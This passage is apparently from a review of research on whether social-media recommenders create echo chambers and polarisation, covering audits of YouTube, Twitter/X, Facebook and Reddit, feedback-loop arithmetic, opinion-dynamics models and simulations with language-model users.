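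### User choice and recommendation on YouTube

Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of YouTube's recommendations by using automated accounts instead of human viewers. Joe Whittaker and colleagues (2021) left their accounts inactive for a week in early 2019. In the second week, one account interacted mainly with far-right material, another interacted mainly with apolitical material, and a third remained inactive. The far-right account became twice as likely to get recommendations that the researchers classified as extreme. A parallel test on Reddit found no significant effect.

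YouTube's recommender evidently responded to the account's behaviour, but few people watch as single-mindedly as that account did. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave bots the viewing histories of real users. Some bots then kept copying the user's actual choices, while others followed the recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the bots that copied users, and the difference was largest for users who had watched a lot of partisan material.

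An experiment with human participants gave a similar result. The NESS's *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), a post on a science blog, describes how researchers recruited 1,639 YouTube users in late 2020 and had them browse while logged in to their own accounts. Half chose videos freely, and the other half followed a rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation. When participants chose freely, conservatives and liberals each picked videos that matched their politics. When they followed a rule, the ideological differences between the videos YouTube offered conservatives and liberals largely disappeared.

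The recommendations did create rabbit holes, which the researchers define as a widening circle of videos related to the first, but the recommendations did not become steadily more extreme. Over time they tended towards moderately conservative videos for both liberals and conservatives. The researchers suggest that YouTube may have had more of these videos, or that the videos may have attracted more views and likes.

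A fixed rule shows what the recommender does when it has no viewer preferences to follow, but few viewers behave that way. Someone who chooses conservative videos every evening trains the recommender to offer more of them, so "user choice" in these studies partly reflects the recommender's influence. The studies also report averages, which can hide a small number of people whom recommendations affect strongly. Even so, the last two studies give little support to the popular view that YouTube leads moderate viewers to extremism. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites other work in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from outside YouTube.

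### Hostility on Twitter

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter, measuring the tone of posts as well as their political leaning. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each. Since the chronological set reflects whom a user follows, differences between the two sets show what ranking adds to that choice.

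The ranked tweets were more partisan, and their authors more often expressed animosity towards the opposing side. Both differences were 0.24 standard deviations (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). The gap in anger was larger, at 0.47 for all tweets and 0.75 for political ones. After reading ranked tweets, participants reported feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political out-group. The researchers found the same pattern when they had GPT-4 label the tweets instead.

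Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but rated the ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18). The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and participants had to consider tweets they might normally have scrolled past. The changes in feeling were reactions to individual tweets, so they do not show a lasting change in attitude.

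The researchers then simulated a feed by keeping the ten tweets, out of about 20, that each participant said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the ranked one. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's out-group and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

By this comparison, Twitter's engagement ranking showed people more tweets from their opponents than they would have chosen to see, which is close to the opposite of a filter bubble. A feed designed to please its users could therefore narrow their exposure. The researchers caution that their pool of tweets was small and that engagement ranking had selected about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the out-group, which users might have kept.

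### Values, replies and Democrats on X

A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the values that people profess with the values expressed in the posts that X ranks highly. It did not measure anger or hatred, although 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) presented it as proof that X learns what users hate and shows them more of it.

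In September and October 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users how important they found 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A browser extension recorded each user's "For You" feed and the posts available from accounts they followed. A language model labelled the values in those posts, and the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the feed. They correlated each person's ranking of the values with the rankings in the posts, on a scale from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

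Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation between users' values and those the algorithm amplified was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The mismatch for Democrats therefore appears real but modest, while the correlation for Republicans is close to zero.

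The researchers suggest that replies are the cause. The posts that participants liked or reposted usually matched their values, so Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university article about the paper, wrongly describes people as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Replies correlated only weakly with participants' values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). If Democrats reply to posts they object to, and X weights replies heavily, the feed will show them more such posts.

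This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. About 65 of the 961 recorded reactions (6.8%) were replies, and Epstein and colleagues say that future work must test the mechanism causally. A simpler explanation is that the algorithm favoured the same values for everyone. It tended to amplify tradition, security and obedience to rules, and to demote caring and concern for others. Doing this for all users would suit Democrats less well, even if the algorithm had not learned what provokes them. Epstein told 404 Media that X might simply have more right-wing content. A separate experiment, summarised in Nature Asia (2026), found that X's algorithm showed users more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets.

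X has changed its ranking since 2024. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded to the study by agreeing that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait". He said that in July 2026 the company had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post" and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data. JOPR found a smaller change in the published code. If the user and the poster follow each other, the code adds 15 to an original post's usual reply weight of 5, which quadruples it.

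### More of the other side, at its worst

The cross-cutting ratio does not measure tone, so it can rise while a feed gets worse. Suppose a user sees 40 political posts, and a change in ranking raises the number from the other side from 6 to 12, doubling the ratio from 0.15 to 0.30. If the original 6 were ordinary arguments and the 12 are insults, the user understands opponents less despite seeing more of their posts. Much of the contact between sides in the Zwarte Piet dispute was similarly hostile.

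Hostile posts from opponents may even strengthen an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense, since members can take each insult as further evidence that outsiders deserve their distrust. Posts by allies can have a similar effect, for example by quoting an opponent's most offensive remark and mocking it. A researcher who classifies posts by their author's politics would count such a post as exposure to the user's own side.

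A ranking change can reduce hostility but also narrow exposure. In the earlier example, the August weights gave the provocative stranger's post a score of 0.17 and the friend's post 0.08. The discount for strangers lowers the first score to 0.13, and if the two friends follow each other, the new bonus raises the second to 0.15, so the friend's post now ranks first. If X's change did reduce ragebait, it may have done so partly by replacing opponents' posts with friends' posts, and the accounts people follow tend to share their values.

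## Recommendations of communities and accounts

The posts a feed can rank depend largely on the accounts a user follows and the communities they have joined. Platforms recommend both, and accepting a recommendation can shape a user's feed for years.

### How platforms find candidates

Friend suggestions rely heavily on existing contacts. According to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, Facebook gathers friends of the user's friends and members of the user's groups, then ranks them by how likely the user is to respond. One signal is the ratio of mutual friends to total friends. Facebook's help page once listed mutual friends as the most common reason for a suggestion, though a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the software used more than 100 signals.

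Facebook chooses which groups to recommend in a similar way. Meta's *Facebook Suggested Groups AI system* explains that candidates may include groups the user's friends have joined and groups on topics the user has recently engaged with. The software removes groups that break Facebook's rules or have few members, then scores the rest on factors such as their size, how often people join them, how well they match the user's past activity and how similar the user is to their existing members. Groups can also gain members through the feed, since Meta's *Facebook Groups Feed AI system* lists a prediction of how likely a user is to join a group after viewing one of its posts.

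Group and friend recommendations can reinforce each other. When a user joins a group, the platform may suggest its members as friends, and when the user befriends some of them, it may suggest their other groups.

Software often measures similarity by comparing numerical profiles it has learned from behaviour. Waller and Anderson (2020) built such profiles for research in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*. They gave each of Reddit's 10,006 largest communities a list of 150 numbers, and their software adjusted the numbers until communities with similar commenters had similar lists. The software ignored the content of the comments. Two communities can have similar profiles without sharing any members. For example, if many people in r/trucks and many people in r/golf also comment in r/AskMen, the profiles of r/trucks and r/golf will tend to become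 more similar.

A recommender can also give each user a profile and suggest whatever is closest to it. Someone who joins a hunting group might then see a suggestion for a conservative politics group because the two groups' memberships overlap, even if that person has shown no interest in politics.

Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection*, measured how strongly recommendation models favour a user's own cluster. They used records from Gowalla, a social network where people logged the places they visited, and clustered users and places by who went where. Places from a user's own cluster made up 78% of past visits but 90% of the top 20 recommendations. The increase was generally larger for users who already kept mostly to their own cluster, while those with the most varied histories got recommendations slightly more varied than their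 past visits. Choosing a café is very different from choosing a political group, but similar models can recommend either.

### Two clusters and a friends-of-friends rule

Suppose 40 people form two clusters of 20, one left-wing and one right-wing. Everyone has nine friends in their own cluster and one in the other. Anna, who is left-wing, is not friends with 10 people in her own cluster and 19 in the other. If software suggested one of these 29 people to her at random, it would pick someone right-wing about two-thirds of the time.

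A friends-of-friends rule ranks the strangers by how many friends they share with Anna. A typical left-wing stranger shares about four, because the two of them have many friends in the same small cluster. A right-wing stranger can share at most two: that person's only left-wing friend and Anna's only right-wing friend. So Anna's top five suggestions will almost certainly all be left-wing. If she accepts them, the left-wing share of her friends rises from 90% to 93%, and her External–Internal index falls from −0.8 to about −0.87.

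The ranking causes most of the echo chamber effect. If the software instead picked one of Anna's friends at random, and then one of that person's friends whom Anna did not know, about a quarter of the people it suggested would be right-wing. Only a tenth of her current friends are, so accepting these suggestions would make her circle more mixed.

The example also assumes that politics divides the clusters. The rule uses no political information. If people had clustered by football team instead, with both parties in each cluster, it would keep fans of the same team together and mix the parties. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), such rules increased the share of links within groups in simulated networks that were already clustered.

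### Facebook's recommendations of political groups

The best-known figure on real recommendations comes from a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a Facebook researcher. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) described it in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, a Wall Street Journal investigation. Lee had found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups, most of them private or secret. She attributed "64% of all extremist group joins" to Facebook's recommendation tools, mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

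The 64% figure measures how people joined extremist groups, and the article gives no comparable figure for ordinary groups. If recommendations also accounted for 64% of joins to gardening groups, Facebook was promoting groups in general, including extremist ones. Some people who joined through a recommendation would have found the group anyway. The presentation dealt with Germany, although other employees said the problems were not unique to that country. Even so, Facebook could see these joins directly, which outsiders cannot, and Lee concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem".

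Facebook data scientists working on polarisation found that hobby groups, by contrast, often brought people from different backgrounds together constructively. Their team considered changing the software to suggest a wider range of groups than people would ordinarily encounter. It warned that its proposals might reduce engagement, and later disbanded.

In October 2020 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that the company had stopped recommending political groups. The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) tested this with a panel of more than 1,900 American users. In December 2020, 12 of the 100 groups that Facebook suggested most often to the panel were political. Among the 100 most often suggested to Trump voters, nearly a quarter were political, compared with 15% for Biden voters and none for people who had not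 voted. Facebook replied that it had a clear policy against such recommendations and was investigating.

The political suggestions mostly matched the user's side. A third of those on the Biden voters' list were not left-leaning, but these were largely groups for anti-Trump Republicans, so a measure based on party would have overstated the variety of the suggestions. Shared friends explain little of the pattern, since the suggested political groups contained one of the user's friends only 1.4% of the time for Trump voters and 2.4% for Biden voters. Past activity or similarity to the group's members seems a more likely explanation, though The Markup could not establish how Facebook chose the groups. The Markup's panel was older, whiter and more educated than the American public.

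Meta has since reversed the policy. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that the company was "bringing back civic content", as Combs (2025) reported in *How Meta's content moderation changes will put more politics in your feed*. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* now lists "Groups You Should Join" among the places where political recommendations may appear. An earlier version of the page, *Approach to political content*, did not list it for Facebook. One of the two tools that Lee singled out in 2016 may therefore suggest political groups again.

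### An audit of Twitter's suggestions

*Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature during the 2022 midterm elections. The researchers created 20 automated accounts, each of which began by following one candidate for the US Senate. Half followed every account Twitter suggested, in small batches twice a day. The other half ignored the suggestions and followed people retweeted by accounts they already followed. The researchers stopped each account once it followed as many people as a typical real follower of the same candidate.

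A followed account counted as left- or right-leaning if at least 80% of its election retweets came from influencers on that side, and as neutral otherwise. The table shows the average share of followed accounts that leaned the same way as the first candidate.

| First candidate | Twitter's suggestions | Friends' retweets | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 19.6% | 78.9% | 42.5% |
| Democrat | 40.5% | 51.2% | 46.7% |

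Twitter's suggestions led to tight-knit networks, as the friends-of-friends example would predict. The accounts in them followed one another more often than those in the retweet networks did. Yet these networks were the least politically uniform of the three. For accounts that started with a Republican, the suggestions also led to less misinformation. Tweets about misleading election claims made up 0.21% of what these accounts could have seen, compared with 0.74% for those that followed retweets.

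The lower uniformity may reflect exposure to neutral accounts more than to political opponents. For the Republican accounts that followed suggestions, Duskin and colleagues report an External–Internal index of 0.61, calculated as (80.4 − 19.6) / 100, which counts neutral accounts as outsiders. Twitter also suggested much more popular accounts than the retweets did, so well-known accounts with no clear politics may have displaced partisan ones. Some suggestions crossed the political divide, since two of the accounts that started with a Republican ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts.

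Twenty accounts is a small sample, and Twitter suspended one of them. Each started from a single candidate, so a few early suggestions could have affected everything that followed. The automated accounts never liked or posted anything and, unlike real users, accepted every suggestion. Real followers of the candidates fell between the two groups, which could happen if people pick the like-minded accounts from a more mixed list.

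*Polarization dynamics in science and conspiratorial forums on Reddit* cites work by Du and Gregory, who found that Twitter users were three to four times as likely to form new connections within existing groups as across them. The audit gives some reason to think that users' own choices account for much of the political sorting, but Twitter's suggestions may well have tightened these groups.

### Whether the communities are closed

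Three studies of Reddit seem to disagree about how often members of like-minded communities argue with outsiders.

Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021), in *The echo chamber effect on social media*, compared more than a million active users of Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. They estimated users' leanings from the news sites they linked to or the posts they liked, and checked whether connected users had similar leanings. On Facebook and Twitter they did, and users formed separate clusters on opposing sides. Reddit users formed a single left-leaning community, and Gab users a single right-leaning one. The researchers could not tell whether Reddit and Gab had no echo chambers or whether each dataset came from inside one.

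The researchers defined a connection differently on each platform: following someone on Twitter, commenting under the same post on Facebook, and replying to someone on Reddit, which people also do to argue. They also analysed each Reddit community separately, which cannot reveal any separation between communities such as r/politics and r/The_Donald. Facebook still looked more segregated than Reddit when they compared news consumption on the two platforms, but they could estimate leanings for only 15–20% of the Reddit users.

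Definitions also affect the result on Twitter. Pratelli, Saracco and Petrocchi (2024), in *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers*, used a stricter statistical test and placed only about 0.35% of users in Italy's debate over Covid-19 vaccination in echo chambers. Those users produced nearly a third of the retweets.

*No echo in the chambers of political interactions on Reddit* (De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini, 2021) examined replies between Trump and Clinton supporters on r/politics in 2016. It identified 31,218 supporters by their posts in the candidates' own communities. Clinton supporters addressed 72% of their replies to Trump supporters, and Trump supporters addressed 38% of theirs to Clinton supporters. Because the two groups differed in size and activity, the study compared these figures with random pairings that preserved the number of replies each person sent and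 received. Replies between the two groups were more common than in the random pairings, with an odds ratio of 1.195, but less positive in tone than replies within each group.

The same people could also talk in communities that were more closed. r/The_Donald excluded dissenters, and the Clinton communities banned campaigning for other candidates. Even on r/politics, readers may have seen much less of the exchange between the two sides than its participants did. Clinton supporters' comments had much higher average scores, so Trump supporters' comments probably tended to appear lower in the threads.

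Waller and Anderson used their numerical profiles of Reddit communities to place each one on a left–right scale, according to whether its commenters overlapped more with those of left-wing communities such as r/democrats or right-wing ones such as r/Conservative. The most right-wing communities hosted 16% of Reddit's political discussion, but people who commented in them made an average of 62% of their political comments there. For the most left-wing communities, the figures were 8% and 44%.

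Reddit became much more polarised in 2016. Communities on the far left and far right grew from 2.8% of political activity in January 2015 to 24.8% in November 2016, and the overall shift came entirely from the right. New and newly political users accounted for much of the change. If the people who began commenting on politics in 2016 had been only as polarised as the average user in 2015, the change would have been less than half as large. The share of users who moved substantially towards the extremes over a year was 2–3% before 2016 and reached 11.3% in November 2016.

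This is evidence against the idea that Reddit steadily radicalised its members, but the measure records only where people comment, not what they write. It counts a Clinton supporter's arguments in r/Conservative as right-wing activity and does not detect when someone's views harden within a single community.

All three results could describe the same person. Suppose a Trump supporter writes 100 political comments, 62 of them in right-wing communities where almost everyone agrees. The other 38 are on r/politics, and 14 of those reply to Clinton supporters. Waller and Anderson would find a strong concentration on the right. De Francisci Morales and colleagues would look only at the 38 and find plenty of contact with the other side. Cinelli and colleagues would find one community in each place they looked. None of the studies reports the kind of figure that covers all of this person's comments,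 14% of which reply to opponents.

The studies also do not show how much recommendations contributed, because they record where people ended up and whom they talked to, but not what led them there. Waller and Anderson chose Reddit partly because it had used little personalised recommendation. Their findings suggest that people can sort themselves into like-minded communities without much help, but Facebook's suggestions could still add to that sorting. Cinelli and colleagues point out that Reddit users can adjust their feed algorithm, while De Francisci Morales and colleagues suggest that networks built on personal ties may encourage echo chambers more than forums do, and comparing platforms cannot separate these explanations.

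A platform could measure how much its recommender contributes to users' choice of communities by withholding or changing suggestions for randomly chosen users and tracking which communities they join. Reddit would now be a good place to try this, because the data in all three studies end by 2018, before Reddit moved towards personalised feeds.

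## Feedback between users and recommenders over time

A recommender learns from what users do, but users can only react to what it has shown them. Someone who sees mostly left-wing posts will click mostly on left-wing posts, whatever they would have done with an even mix. If the recommender treats those clicks as a direct measure of taste, it will show more left-wing posts and collect more left-wing clicks. A slight preference can lead to a one-sided feed in this way, even if the user's taste never changes.

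Suppose a user clicks on 60% of the posts they see from side A and 40% of those from side B, and the software sets each round's mix to match the previous round's clicks. It starts with 50 posts from each side. The user clicks on 30 from A and 20 from B, so the next round has 60 posts from A and 40 from B. These bring 36 clicks and 16 clicks, which raises A's share to 69%. If a is A's current share of the feed,

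next share of A = 0.6a / (0.6a + 0.4(1 − a))

Each round multiplies the odds of A (its share divided by B's) by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A has 88% of the feed after five rounds and 98% after ten. By then, 99% of the user's clicks go to A. A researcher with only the click data would take the user for a committed partisan, even though the user would still click on two in five posts from B. If the user's taste reversed, the feed would need ten more rounds to return to an even mix.

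The outcome depends on how the software uses the clicks. If it divided each side's clicks by the number of posts shown from that side, it would recover the true rates of 60% and 40%, and a mix based on those rates would stay at 60% A. Engagement ranking could be much worse, because a feed that ranked posts only by their predicted chance of a click would fill every place with A at once. In practice, posts differ in many other ways, so a good post from B can rank above a dull one from A.

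Filling some places at random limits the drift. If a fifth of the places are always split evenly between A and B, the mix settles near 76% A. This is still well above 60%, but B keeps almost a quarter of the feed, and the software keeps learning how the user reacts to B.

Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, modelled a loop in which the user's interests change too. Their simulated users move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, and a confirmation bias makes them more likely to approve of items that fit their existing interests. Using data from the consumer review site Ciao, they found that recommendations covered a narrower variety of categories over time at every level of randomness and personalisation they tested. More personalisation meant less variety overall. They also proved that, under certain conditions, variety must fall, but the proof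 depends heavily on the assumption that every approved item sharpens the user's interests. The study measured variety in types of product, not viewpoints.

Feedback between users and real recommenders does not necessarily escalate like this. In a study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bots that copied users' viewing histories and then followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan material than those users did.

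### Rules for how opinions move

To predict whether a one-sided feed will change opinions, a model needs a rule for how people respond to what they read. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* cites Mäs and Bischofberger's finding that whether personalisation increases polarisation depends largely on this rule. The table compares four common rules.

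| Rule | Post from the reader's own side | Post from the other side | Likely effect of hiding the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Small pull towards it | Larger pull towards it | Keeps the sides apart |
| Bounded confidence | Pull towards it | No effect if it is too far away | Little direct effect |
| Persuasion by arguments | New reasons can push the reader further out | New reasons can pull the reader back | Drives the sides apart |
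| Repulsion | Pull towards it | Pushes the reader away | Stops the sides moving apart |

The rule about arguments can produce Sunstein's result, which the simple averaging equation could not. Two people who hold the same view for different reasons may each become more convinced when they share those reasons. *Differentiation without Distancing* (2013) shows that such exchanges can split a population into two camps even if nobody is repelled by opponents, and warns that personalised search and social networks make these exchanges more common. If repulsion describes people better, the same personalisation would help to prevent such a split.

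Bounded confidence means people move only towards views near their own. If someone at 0.2 on the scale from −1 to +1 has a tolerance of 0.45 and reads posts at 0.1, 0.5 and −0.6, they ignore the last and move towards 0.3, the average of the other two. Under plain averaging, they would count all three posts and move towards zero. In the simplest version of the model, people meet in random pairs and move closer if they are within each other's tolerance. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, made meetings more likely between people with similar opinions, as a recommender might, and found that opinions became more fragmented and polarised.

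Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, also let the network change. They simulated 500 people with opinions spread evenly across the scale and a tolerance of 0.45. In each round, everyone reads posts from the accounts they follow and up to ten recommended posts, then shifts their opinion towards the average of the posts within their tolerance. Some also unfollow an account whose post was too far from their own view and follow the author of a recommended post they found acceptable. One recommender picks the posts closest to the user's opinion, and another picks posts by people who share many contacts with the user.

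When opinions and networks changed at similar speeds, recommendations based on opinion tended to make the network segregate before opinions split. With recommendations based on shared contacts, opinions more often split first. A platform that waited for signs of polarised opinion could therefore act too late, after many ties between the camps had gone. Without reposting, societies that segregated first almost always reached consensus eventually, but with reposting many stayed polarised.

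Opinion-based recommendations also helped some societies reach consensus without going through a highly polarised period, so the results are less gloomy than the title suggests. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested the model against real discussions. The model is also limited by its rule that people ignore posts far from their own views, which means the recommender can affect opinions only by supplying nearby views and new contacts. As in the simple averaging equation, nobody is pushed outwards, so "polarisation" here means only that people gather in separate groups.

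### Changing the ties between people

Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, used an averaging model in which each person has a fixed inner opinion and a changeable expressed one:

expressed opinion = (s + Σ wⱼzⱼ) / (1 + Σ wⱼ)

Here, s is the person's inner opinion, zⱼ is the expressed opinion of contact j, and wⱼ is the strength of the tie between them. In the extended model, a "network administrator" represents the platform. Once opinions have settled, the administrator strengthens some ties and weakens others to reduce disagreement between contacts, much as a feed might show people more posts they agree with. The administrator must keep each person's total interaction the same and can change the network only up to a set limit. Opinions then settle again, and the cycle repeats.

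Chitra and Musco tried this on networks of 556 Reddit users and 548 Twitter users, measuring polarisation by how widely opinions spread around the average. When the limit allowed changes half as large as the original ties (by a sum-of-squares measure), polarisation rose about 700-fold on Reddit and 60-fold on Twitter.

Multiples this large are possible because the opinions began close to consensus. If two equal camps have inner opinions of +1 and −1, and each person has k contacts in the other camp, then by Chitra and Musco's analysis expressed opinions settle at about ±1/(2k + 1). That is about ±0.09 with five such contacts, ±0.33 with one and ±1 with none. Going from five contacts to one multiplies polarisation by about 13. The number of contacts within each camp makes no difference, because everyone in a camp expresses the same opinion. Chitra and Musco call this easily broken agreement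 "fragile consensus".

The consensus depends heavily on how readily people in the model go along with their contacts. The Reddit users had about 32 contacts each, so if every tie has a strength of 1, a typical person's inner opinion counts for only 3% of what they express. The researchers estimated these inner opinions by running the model backwards from the sentiment of users' posts. Two users counted as tied if they had both posted in at least two of the same communities besides r/politics, so they may never have read each other's posts. The 700-fold figure is best read as a property of the model, not as a forecast for Reddit. Chitra and Musco also found that a small change to the administrator's goal greatly reduced the effect while raising disagreement by at most 5%.

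A recommender can also polarise a network without using information about anyone's opinions. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, modelled software that connects people who share many contacts, like the friends-of-friends rule in Anna's example. These connections increased polarisation by creating well-defined communities, even though no one chose contacts by opinion. In a population where some people shifted towards the opinions of opponents they met and others shifted away, connecting people with few shared contacts favoured moderate opinions.

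*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) obtained a similar result from an adaptive voter model, in which people who disagree with a contact either adopt the contact's opinion or replace the contact with someone who agrees. When the replacement could be anyone in the network, the network usually split into two separate camps. When the replacement had to be a friend of a friend, polarisation was higher and the network broke into many smaller pieces.

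In these models, people in a tight community come to agree. Duskin and colleagues' audit only partly fits this account, because Twitter's suggestions produced tighter but less politically uniform networks than friends' retweets did.

People's starting networks matter as much as the algorithm. *The echoes from social media* (Chueca Del Cerro, 2026) separately varied how alike the people in each simulated person's network were and how strongly an algorithm favoured information that confirmed their views. Exposure to information mattered most for the formation of echo chambers when people began with a random, diverse set of contacts, plausibly because an algorithm has little left to filter out for someone whose contacts already agree. Echo chambers that the model created artificially did not always last, even with filtering. *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*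 likewise concludes that filtering might worsen polarisation but that the organisation of social ties is a key factor. Friends on Facebook already tend to share political views, so these models would predict that ranking has a fairly small additional effect there, which is roughly what Bakshy and colleagues measured.

Effects can also look smaller in a model built to resemble a real platform. Koley and Digrajkar calibrated their model with data from the decentralised network Mastodon and compared introducing recommendations early and late. The resulting simulated networks differed in clustering by 10% with 100 users and by 6% with 5,000. The paper contradicts itself about which timing produced more clustering.

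### Simulated users

Equations usually represent a polite argument and an insult identically if both express the same position. To capture the difference, some researchers now simulate users with language models. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, gave a model 500 personas based on respondents to an American election survey. In each of 10,000 steps, one simulated user wrote a post about a news story or reposted something from a feed of ten posts, and could also follow other users.

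The users soon sorted themselves by party. The External–Internal index averaged −0.84, which means about 92% of ties joined people from the same party. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and more partisan users were slightly more popular. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that echo chambers can arise without recommendation algorithms.

Larooij and Törnberg's basic platform had a simple recommender. Half of each feed came from accounts the user followed, and the other half was widely reposted posts from other accounts. This ranks posts by engagement but does not personalise them. A version that chose the second half by recency instead is a better test, and party sorting did not decrease in that version. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that reposting is enough to sustain the loop. People repost what they agree with, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and the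 accounts those followers then follow determine what they see next.

None of the six changes Larooij and Törnberg tested solved the problem. Showing more posts from the other party had little effect. Favouring posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning raised the index only to −0.74 and concentrated attention on fewer posts. Chronological order spread followers more evenly but strengthened the link between extreme views and popularity. They deliberately made the changes stronger than a platform probably would, so they regard the results as upper limits.

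Törnberg later co-wrote the most serious objection to this work, *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026). The study kept the simulated platform fixed and removed statements from the personas, such as that the user hates Donald Trump, is a strong Democrat or voted for Joe Biden. With all of these statements included, almost no ties crossed party lines. Without them, the share of cross-party ties rose towards 21.5%, the figure for a real Twitter network of American state legislators, even though the simulated users kept their ideology and the issues they cared about.

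The full personas were caricatures even before they interacted with anyone. Every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican described Democrats in similar terms. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that this happens because surveys ask people about politics whether or not they care about it, and the persona then turns each answer into a standing instruction. They warn against choosing the persona that gives the most realistic network, because no version matched all the real-world figures they checked. Larooij and Törnberg's result therefore shows that extremely partisan users can segregate without personalised ranking, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary people would.

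Other simulations have the opposite problem. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, reports that simulated users often drift towards consensus when they run on aligned models, which are trained to be helpful and harmless. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites one study in which simulated users converged unless the researchers induced a confirmation bias, and another in which thousands polarised by themselves. Freedom to choose contacts may explain some of the difference. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, users who chose their own contacts formed like-minded clusters, but one camp came to dominate when the researchers imposed a random or fixed network.

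*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) compared recommending new contacts with recommending individual posts. A language model determined how far each post moved a simulated recipient's opinion, based on the post's content and the recipient's stubbornness. Both kinds of recommendation raised average polarisation and extremity, by up to 0.12 on measures that run from 0 to 1. But both also delivered posts to more people than the version without recommendations, and none of the four main conditions recommended people at random, so some of the increase may come from reading more posts, regardless of who wrote them.

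Simulated users may be more reliable for simpler questions. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has co-authors at Meta, tested ways to make 13,835 simulated users engage more with verified news. Adding news to their feeds had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable study of real people, and of similar size relative to the amount added. However, a decision to like a news story is much easier to imitate than years of changing friendships and opinions.

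### How ranking changes what people write

In most of these models, people post what they think, whereas real authors also notice which of their posts do well. In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026), David Clementson argues that people learn from ranking which posts spread, and that this gradually changes the supply of posts available to everyone.

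Suppose half of all posts are measured in tone and half are provocative, and ranking gets a provocative post 1.5 times as many readers as a measured one. If authors divide each month's posts in proportion to the readers each kind brought them the month before, provocative posts make up 77% of all posts after three months, by the same arithmetic as in the 60–40 example. Real authors would adjust more slowly, and some not at all, but the share of provocative posts would still rise.

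This loop also affects people who avoid the ranked feed, because someone who switches to chronological order still has to choose from what authors have written. It also makes random posts a less effective remedy. The earlier example split a fifth of places evenly between the two sides. If a platform instead filled those places with random posts from the whole supply, and 80% of that supply came from side A, the user's mix would settle near 91% A instead of 76%.

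Field experiments that change the feed for only some users would largely miss this effect, because both groups read posts from the same authors. Clementson therefore argues that mixed findings on short-term persuasion do not rule out serious harm to the supply of information. The findings are also consistent with no such harm, and a commentary cannot settle the question.

There is better evidence that people who post learn from feedback. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reports that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when they are inaccurate. Also rewarding accuracy reduced misinformation while maintaining engagement. But users would learn much the same thing from likes on a chronological feed, so ranking probably strengthens this effect more than it creates it. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models the loop between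 users' behaviour and ranking, and finds that giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation and polarisation. Neither work measures whether the supply of political viewpoints narrows.

In the 70–30 community, the discussion could narrow without anyone deleting a comment. If the 30 minority members see their comments ranked low every time, some may stop writing. If half of them stop, the minority would supply only 15 of every 85 comments, or 18%. Even a random selection of ten comments would then include fewer than two from the minority on average, so a researcher who compared the visible comments with the whole thread would find no narrowing from the ranking.

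## Whether changing a feed changes political opinions

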